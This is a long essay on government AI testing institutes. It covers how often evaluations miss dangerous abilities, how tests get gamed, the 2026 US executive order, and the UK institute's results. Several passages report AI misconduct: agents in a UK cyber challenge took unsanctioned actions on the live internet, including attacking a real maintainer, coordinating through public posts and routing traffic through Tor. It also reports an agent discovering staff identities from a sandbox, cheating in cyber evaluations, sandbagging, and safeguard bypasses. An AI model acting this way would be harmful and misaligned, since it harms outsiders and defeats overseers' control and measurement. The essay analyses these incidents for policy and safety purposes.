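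|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| 60% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

Before the test, the chance that the model was dangerous was 10%. A minister who would accept a 2% chance could reasonably rely on a pass if the test catches 90% of dangerous models, but not if it catches 60%. With either test, the evaluators would report only that they found nothing. If the minister assumes the test catches 90% when it catches 60%, the chance that the model is dangerous is nearly four times what they think. In 2023 nobody could have told the minister which test they had, because hardly anyone had measured how often evaluators missed a dangerous ability.

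A test that people trust too much can still do some good. If companies hold back every model that fails and release every model that passes, the 60% test lets through 40 of 100 dangerous models, compared with all 100 if companies released everything untested. The test makes matters worse only if companies would otherwise have held back, or put strong safeguards on, more than 60 of those models. In 2023 companies were releasing models without waiting for governments, so there was fairly little caution for a government test to replace. There was more by late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying models voluntarily.

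### The Volkswagen comparison

Developers can also make a good test worse by training models to pass it, which Shevlane and colleagues compared to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist who had helped to create and advise the taskforce behind Britain's institute, described the scandal in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (2024). The US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2015 that the cars changed how their engines ran during laboratory tests to reduce pollution. On the road, they emitted nitrogen oxides at about 40 times the American limit. The scandal led to a recall of 8.5 million cars in Europe alone.

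The regulators had limited emissions but had not ruled out lowering them only for the test. Gal concluded that evaluators should always assume someone has a strong reason to beat their test. He had learned this partly from running public competitions. In one, teams built software to mark brain tumours on scans and show where it was uncertain. One obvious measure of safety was how rarely the software mistook healthy tissue for a tumour, but software that never reported a tumour would get a perfect score. The organisers spent many meetings closing such loopholes. Once the competition began, the entrants had a reason to look for more, and the organisers revised the measure for the following year.

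A test can fail in this way even if nobody cheats. Gal imagined a competition for AI systems that give cooking advice, in which the organisers publish their safety questions. Every team makes sure its system answers those questions safely, so every system appears to pose no risk. But a new question might still lead one of them to recommend putting fingers in boiling oil. Keeping the questions secret helps, but developers who can submit repeatedly may still adapt to them by seeing whether their scores improve. Britain's institute gave companies feedback on their models, which helped them fix problems but carried this risk.

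In the invented example, a test that once caught 90% of dangerous models might catch only 30% after developers spent several years adapting to it. The chance that a passing model was dangerous would then rise from 1.2% to 7.6%, and officials who relied on the old figure would not know it had risen.

The comparison with cars has limits. Volkswagen's cars had to pass emissions tests before it could sell them, whereas Britain's institute had no power over releases, so AI companies had less to gain from cheating. But cheating would be harder to discover, because nobody can safely check whether a model would help a terrorist in real use the way anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust on the road.

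Gal also recommended that different people design the test and attack the model. Designers try to close loopholes that exaggerate the risk, while red-teamers try to produce the worst result they can. Someone doing both jobs might go easy on the model, or tune an attack to the test questions and make the model look more dangerous than it is. Even a small institute could have separated these jobs in 2023.

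### When a failure to find danger is good evidence

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examined arguments that a model is safe because tests found no dangerous abilities. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They wrote that such arguments often assume that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see weaker warning signs before a dangerous ability arrives.

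They had an example against the first assumption. In one set of cyber tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws known as buffer overflows. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. An official who had seen only the first result would have thought the model nearly useless for this kind of attack.

The second assumption fails if the dangerous ability appears after the warning sign but before the next scheduled test. The two might also appear together, for example if a new way of prompting the model improves both at once.

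Barnett and Thiergart accepted that a clean result could be useful against human misuse. If evaluators were consistently better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, their failure to find any would suggest that attackers would fail too. Evaluators could gain this advantage by working with a version of the model that has no safety training, but they would lose much of it if someone stole the model or the developer let anyone download it. They would also find it much easier to outperform amateurs than a hostile state. The argument doesn't work for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no person had brought out.

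Evaluations cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities, but officials don't always need one. A model that passed a test known to catch 90% of dangerous models would be much less likely to be dangerous, though nobody in 2023 could show they had such a test.

Barnett and Thiergart also saw that people could use the immaturity of the science selectively. After an alarming result, a company or government under economic pressure might argue that the methods are too immature to justify stopping. If it still accepts reassuring results from the same methods, testing can only encourage a release. They wanted developers to set cautious limits in advance and halt development when a result crossed one, at least until they could make a better case that continuing was safe.

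*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes much further, arguing that companies whose research might cause human extinction should have to prove beyond doubt that it will not. No existing test could provide such proof, so the argument amounts to a case for stopping the research, and better evaluations would do little to answer it.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), an executive order on testing advanced models before release. The order asks companies to submit their most powerful models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and directs agencies to develop tests of cyber abilities. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The final version rules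 out using the testing framework to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that companies gained considerable influence over which models the order would cover. David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump, understood the order to cover only models that were a large step forward in cyber ability, not routine updates.

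Critics said the order offered "only performative reassurances" that the government was monitoring AI risks and changed very little about how and when companies release models. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported the criticism the next day, under a headline about deep cuts to the government's security teams.

The charge of false reassurance is somewhat unfair, because the White House promised little. It announced, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Nobody who read that would assume that officials had checked every new model. But many people will hear only that the government tests AI before release, and may suppose that it tested the model they use.

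The critics had a stronger case if they doubted how much testing officials could do in thirty days. That is too short for anything like Hong's eight-week laboratory trial, but more reasonable for the cyber tests that the order emphasises, provided the agencies have enough skilled staff.

Outsiders also had little way to judge the tests. The agencies' cyber benchmarks were to be classified. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it had completed in August. Months earlier, a page about testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI had disappeared from an official website, and officials did not immediately explain why, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Governments have good reasons to hide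 test questions, but much less reason to hide which dangers they test for, how long the work takes or which models they have tested.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the order's voluntary approach but thought it gave the director of the National Security Agency too much discretion over which models to examine. He feared that the government could use that discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. If he was right, government involvement could make people trust test results too little as well as too much.

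### Whether government tests changed any releases

The government had affected two major releases within weeks, which is evidence against the prediction that little would change. However, neither case clearly began with a government test.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

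According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The Stanford security expert Alex Stamos told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action (Gorge News Center, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). If he and Anthropic were right, officials treated a minor finding as a serious danger, which is the opposite of false confidence.

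Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that researchers at CAISI, the American testing institute, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Here a company was using a government test to reassure the public. The phrase was Anthropic's description of CAISI's view, and the announcement did not include the number of attacks CAISI had tried or the kind of attacker it had in mind. CAISI's praise also covered the old safeguards, which the Amazon researchers had bypassed. Strong safeguards can have a narrow gap, but a customer could not tell from the praise how likely another gap was. The 99% figure doesn't help much because it covers only a technique that Anthropic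 already knew about, rather like a score on Gal's published cooking questions.

Anthropic qualified its claims. It thought that probably no model could be made fully resistant to such attacks, and it expected people to find more. It also pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when an attack on a model's safeguards was serious enough to act on. It proposed rating each attack by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it works for, how easily someone could put it to real use and how easily others could find it. The public would learn much more from such ratings than from the phrase "extraordinarily strong".

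On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 government-approved customers. OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities, but it said the government had asked it to delay the public release and did not cite a test result, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing his customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were making such decisions company by company, without any law or process.

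Officials could have answered her by describing, in general terms, anything worrying they had found in the model. If they had found nothing, they were restricting access without the evidence that testing is supposed to provide.

Later in the year, companies chose to delay models themselves. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers were concerned about security (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model so that researchers could develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to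 address security*). These decisions suggest that companies will sometimes act on worrying evidence without an official verdict.

The British institute could not count on seeing a model before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British until American authorities had tested them. The companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Politico relied on unnamed sources, and neither company had responded to Kelly's request for confirmation. If the report is accurate, anyone in Britain who assumed that their government had tested these models before launch was mistaken. A public list of the models tested would have corrected that mistake, whereas better testing methods would not have.

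### Disclaimers, published limits and no power to approve

The British government had tried to prevent false confidence from the start by refusing to call any system safe. Such disclaimers help people who read them, but others tend to leave them out when they repeat the results. A trade group used the results of NIST's face recognition tests to defend the technology despite NIST's careful warnings about the tests.

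Supporters of testing may also want it to increase confidence. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) lists greater trust in AI systems among people and institutions as one benefit of an effective testing regime. That is reasonable if the tests deserve the trust, and Anthropic warned that tests that were easy to run but measured safety inaccurately might achieve nothing substantive. But a company benefits from public trust in its products whether or not the tests are good.

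If the institute has no power to approve models, a company will find it harder to present a clean result as official permission, but nobody will have to act on a bad result. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* names misinterpretation and the "normalization of inaction" among four threats to the future of evaluations in AI policy. People could get used to alarming results that lead to nothing, which would make the next warning less effective.

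On the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, along with independent audits. Compulsory testing would prevent companies from opting out. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* noted that it would also favour large, well-funded companies such as OpenAI. If a failure could block a release, the public would naturally treat a pass as approval.

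Publishing a test's limits is the most useful of these safeguards, especially if the limits appear in the same sentence as the result. An institute that knew its detection rate could write, for example, that it had found no dangerous ability but that its test would probably miss such an ability four times out of ten. An institute in 2023 would have had to write that it did not know how often its test missed such an ability. A minister reading that should have treated a failure to find dangerous abilities as little evidence of safety.

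### Documented and predicted overtrust

Volkswagen's cars are a documented case of an official test giving false confidence, and in the face recognition industry, people have claimed too much for a government's test results. There is less evidence about government tests of AI models. Anthropic's announcement shows that a company will cite such tests to reassure people, but not that anyone took a greater risk because of it. Shevlane and colleagues, Barnett and Thiergart, and the critics of Trump's order were all making predictions.

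The predictions of false confidence may still be right. Governments and companies keep most discussions about releases confidential, so someone could rely too heavily on a test that found no problems without outsiders finding out. If a model later caused harm, investigators would still have to show that the test had influenced the decision to release it.

An institute could study this problem by showing officials invented test results, with the government's name on some copies and the test's detection rate on others, and asking which models they would allow companies to release. If the government's name made officials more willing to approve a model, and the detection rate did not make them more careful, the institute would have good reason to change how it reported its results. The experiment would not require access to any company's model, so an institute could have run it in 2023.

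## Whether the institutes did build the science

People who wanted an institute in order to improve the science were making a prediction, and by late 2026 there were nearly three years of evidence to check it against. If they were right, the institutes should have done most of these things:

- produced methods and tools that other evaluators could reuse
- replicated important results
- helped governments and companies agree on standards
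- found problems that developers had missed
- done useful work that nobody else would have done.

It is hardest to check whether the institutes added research that would not have happened without them, because companies and private evaluators were also improving their tests. An institute could publish a great deal and still add little if it mostly hired people who would have done the same research elsewhere.

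### The first published results

When the British institute's chair joined the government in June 2023, the department that would run the institute had one AI researcher. By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). It had also tested a leading model before release.

UK AISI published its first detailed results that month. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covers five models that were already in public use and identifies them only by colour. The tests were much better than the demonstrations at Bletchley.

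The institute tested models' cyber abilities with 105 challenges that required finding a short piece of text hidden in a computer system. Eighty-three came from a competition for high-school students and 12 from one for university students. The best models solved more than half of the school challenges but made little progress on most kinds of university challenge. Experts wrote the other ten privately, so the models could not have seen the answers during training. The models did about as well on these as on the public ones, which suggests that they had not simply memorised solutions. However, ten challenges were too few to detect a small difference.

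In chemistry and biology, the institute asked more than 600 private questions and compared the models with human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most models did about as well as the experts. The 2023 microbiology scores had no such comparison. But in the institute's comparison, only two experts answered the basic biology questions, and only three answered the questions in each of two other areas.

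The institute used another AI model to mark the answers and checked its marking against people's. Less than 1% of the time, the model marked an answer correct when people had marked it wrong. It was less reliable on partly correct answers. Its agreement with human markers was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between the human markers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

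As agents, the two best models completed 20% to 40% of software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and none of the longer ones. The institute's agent software scored 25% on a public test, compared with 32% for the best software available. The gap gave readers a rough idea of how far the institute's elicitation lagged.

The institute attacked the safeguards of four models, and each model complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. The institute also checked that its attacks did not make the models noticeably worse at answering harmless questions on similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably as accurate as the models' usual answers. The earlier demonstration with Faculty AI had not settled this.

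Outsiders could not repeat these tests without the private questions and the models' names, but they could now criticise the methods.

In October 2024 the UK AI Security Institute described another improvement. Staff planned each evaluation in detail before getting access to the model, writing down the tasks, the scoring and the form the results would take, and had the plan and a draft report reviewed. They left the final prompts open because they had to adapt them to the model. The main aim was to avoid mistakes under time pressure, but a written plan also makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Such a plan could have prevented much of the argument over OpenAI's biology trial.

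### Inspect

The institute's clearest contribution to other people's work is Inspect, a free software library for running evaluations, which it released in spring 2024. An evaluator supplies questions or tasks, and Inspect sends them to the model, connects the model to tools if it has to work as an agent, and scores the results. In November 2024 the institute added dozens of ready-made tests. By then other governments and some leading developers were using Inspect, according to UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

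Inspect reduces the duplicated work that tests such as BBQ required in 2023. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists tools added later for isolating agents from other computers, analysing long records of agents' actions, and deciding when repeating a test further is no longer worthwhile. The institute has also published statistical methods for checking AI markers, which were a weakness of its first results.

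Good software does not make a test valid, since Inspect runs a poor set of biology questions as smoothly as a good one. But if two teams use the same code and get different scores, they can at least rule out differences in the code as the cause.

### Two years of repeated tests

In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together results from more than 30 models. The institute normally gave each model ten attempts at every task. The table shows some of the changes in the best models' results.

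| Kind of task | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% success (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Cyber tasks for someone early in their career | under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself | under 5% success (early 2023) | over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | about 40% below experts' score (2022) | up to 60% above it |

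Governments needed this kind of record for early warning. It covers several companies' models over a long period, and the institute had access to some of the models before release. A developer could have tested its rivals' models once they were public but would seldom have had access to them earlier.

The institute also tried to connect scores on written tests with what people could do. It asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for people with a model as for people with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have. To check its scoring, the institute had some model-written instructions tested in a laboratory.

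The British institute's evidence on laboratory work itself is much harder to judge. The institute reported that beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though keener participants may have both used the model more and worked harder. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used models more did no better at growing cells. The institute's report gives no figures for its laboratory result, so readers cannot tell whether the tasks, the models or the people explain the difference.

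The institute warned that it might be underestimating what models could do, because it often could not fine-tune them and did not always build special software for them. When its staff spent two weeks improving the software around one model, the model's cyber score rose by nearly ten percentage points. The Trends Report doesn't estimate how often the institute's tests miss a dangerous ability. Around the same time, the institute published a comparison of ten ways to catch models that underperform on purpose, which would help with one cause of missed abilities.

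### Simulated attacks from start to finish

The institute's cyber tests have improved the most, partly because it is easy to check whether an attack has worked. Its early challenges each tested one skill, but a real attack may require dozens of steps across several computers. So the institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. The institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

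In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The following month, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

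Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, chance would have produced a rise from three successes to six or more about 18% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved. A warning, though, depends less on the exact rate than on a model having completed the attack at all.

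Counting steps also helped to show partial progress, which the institute had recommended giving credit for in 2024 so that evaluators could see how close a model was to a dangerous ability. Without the step count, officials would have known that Opus 4.6 had not finished, but not that it typically got halfway.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. A security team could use that conclusion to tell who is at risk.

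### How quickly cyber abilities grew

The institute used METR's time horizon to measure progress in cyber tasks, but focused on the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time instead of half the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. At the first rate, the length grows nearly threefold in a year, and at the second nearly sixfold. Some of the change may come from the choice of period, since the later estimate starts with models from late 2024 and the earlier trend went back to 2023.

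Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and the institute could no longer measure them properly. Only six of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

It managed this even though UK AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models from different years easier to compare, but the results understate what an attacker could do by paying for more computing. In the simulated attacks, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that point.

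The institute was building harder tests, but models were overtaking them. In July 2026 it also reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber abilities. Although it could test models on much harder tasks in 2026 than in 2023, by some measures it was no better at finding the limit of a leading model.

The institutes' testing did help governments estimate how long they had to prepare. In July 2026 UK AISI compared leading downloadable models with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The downloadable models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Users can cheaply remove a downloadable model's safeguards, so when a closed model showed a dangerous ability, people might have a similar ability without safeguards within months.

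### Whether anyone could confirm the results

The British and American institutes announced two joint tests in late 2024. US AISI covered them in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

In their first joint exercise, the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", as the regulatory news service MLex reported in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), so they were not replicating each other's work. This let them cover more subjects in the short time before a release. It did much less to show whether either institute's results were reliable, because a British test of one ability cannot reveal a mistake in an American test of another.

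The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in November 2024, worked on reproducibility more directly. In its first exercise, members tested one model with both Inspect and another platform, Moonshot. They recorded their methods, fixed problems in the code together and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The lessons the network published were about how to run such tests, not how the model performed.

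This was a sensible place to begin, because a prompt's layout can affect a score so much that two countries could easily have disagreed about a model when they had only formatted the questions differently. By the third exercise, in 2025, participants including Britain, Japan, Singapore, France and Kenya were trying to align how they tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber-attacks, as UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes. The exercises brought the countries' methods closer together, but they are much weaker evidence that institutes working separately would reach the same conclusion about a new model.

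The best confirmation of a British result came from Lyptus Research, a private firm that measured models' ability to carry out cyberattacks with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The British institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

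These figures are close to the institute's 4.7 months, although the tasks differed and Lyptus used a 50% success rate. The rapid growth is therefore unlikely to have come from a peculiarity of the British tasks. But all three groups used METR's method, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so a fault in that method could have affected all their results.

### Problems that developers had missed

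The institute has repeatedly found unfixed weaknesses in companies' safeguards. In every system it had tested by the end of 2025, it found a "universal jailbreak", a single attack method that works for many kinds of harmful request.

Two examples from the Trends Report show how much the value of such a finding can vary. In one, an expert needed only ten minutes to get a model to answer questions about biological misuse, using an already public weakness that the company or any competent outsider could have found. In the other, on a model released six months later, the expert worked for more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack, which is better evidence that the company gained something from the institute's skill. In February 2026 the institute also published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

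Companies use such findings to strengthen their models, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours fits this claim but does not prove it, because the comparison covers only two models and companies had their own reasons to add protection. Basic attacks still worked on other recent systems, and protection against requests outside biology was often much weaker.

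The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also produced worrying findings. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* described significant shortcomings in the model's safeguards and in how the company had dealt with the model's biological abilities. The centre campaigned for AI regulation, so it had a reason to emphasise these shortcomings. The institutes tested the model before its release on 22 October but published their findings on 19 November, after four weeks of public use.

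### Agents that attacked outsiders

Mythos 5's attack on a real software maintainer in July 2026 was part of a larger incident at the British institute. The institute had run a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35.

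The figure of 9 in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack outsiders elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts it had created. This was also a problem for the test, because the evaluators had meant each run to be a separate attempt.

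Several of the institute's own decisions contributed to the agents' misbehavior. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, had switched off the companies' cyber safeguards, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge.

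The actions began on 25 July. Staff noticed them on 28 July, when a general security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm, largely because the maintainer had become suspicious and rejected the code.

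The institute had some earlier warning that its agents could do more than staff expected. In April it reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. It later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved.

The incident shows that evaluators make a test more dangerous when they remove a model's safeguards and give it realistic tools, though both steps help them learn more about its abilities. The institute has since begun building tighter internet controls and systems that can stop an agent during a run. It also planned to have METR review the incident independently. These precautions will take time and may make some tests less realistic.

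Private testing carries the same hazard. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber evaluations built by one outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. The British institute deserves some credit for publishing an account of its own mistakes, which other evaluators can use. Even so, it would be awkward for a government to demand safe testing from companies if its own tests were less safe than theirs.

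### Missing standards and voluntary access

The institutes have made the least progress on standards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Twenty-eight international partners agreed that the most advanced models should not have certain dangerous abilities without suitable protection. The next step was to decide what level of each ability was too high and which test results would show that a model had reached it.

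In July 2026 the international network was still working out best practice and listing open questions. That October, the British institute published its view of which technical practices AI developers most urgently needed. The field had probably begun to move from the first stage of Apollo Research's timeline to the second, in which specialists informally agree on good methods. It was nowhere near having pass marks that a regulator could defend in court.

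The British institute's access to models improved. In 2024 the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that the institute had probably received only very limited access to the first version of that model. Its main evidence was that Anthropic had not said otherwise, which is fairly weak. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were letting the institute test models with their cyber safeguards switched off, although it still often could not fine-tune models.

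None of this gave the institute a right to test models. In November 2024 the government planned to establish the institute in law, but in 2026 it still received models under voluntary agreements, as Shepparton News noted in its coverage of the July incident. The reported American request that companies test with Washington first shows that such an arrangement could easily break down for reasons unrelated to science.

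### The American record

The American institute had a harder start because its parent agency was short of money for AI and the institute depended on an executive order and on companies' cooperation. In 2025 the government renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety".

It continued to test models. In 2026 its researchers examined the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. By July both it and the British institute had changed their names, but they still worked together on the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found less capable at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models.

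It is harder to say how much CAISI has improved the science, because the government keeps its cyber benchmarks and testing framework secret. Classified tests may be a very good way to warn officials about a particular model, but outside researchers cannot reuse them or find their mistakes, so the tests do little for the science that NIST's consortium promised to build.

### What would have happened without them

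Much of the progress since 2023 would probably have happened anyway. METR invented the time horizon measure that the British institute used, and had examined the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Apollo Research was already testing whether models deceived people, and Anthropic had built its own biology tests before either institute existed. Estimates from METR and Lyptus suggest that officials could have learned from private groups that models' cyber abilities were doubling every few months.

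Some of the British institute's staff would have done useful research elsewhere anyway. Its early recruits included senior people from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Hiring them gave the government expertise it had lacked, but the field gained less than the institute's output suggests.

Inspect is the work least likely to exist in its present form without the institute. A company might have released similar software, but it would have had little reason to maintain it for its competitors and for other governments. The institute's long series of tests on several companies' models may well not have happened otherwise either, especially the tests that used unreleased models or help from national security experts. The institute has also paid for research by others. By February 2026, it and its partners had raised £27 million for alignment research and were funding 60 projects.

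The British government also gained staff who could question a company's results. By 2026, a minister who wanted a second opinion on a new model could ask people who had tested more than 30 models and attacked many of the models' safeguards, though they still could not say how often their tests missed a dangerous ability.
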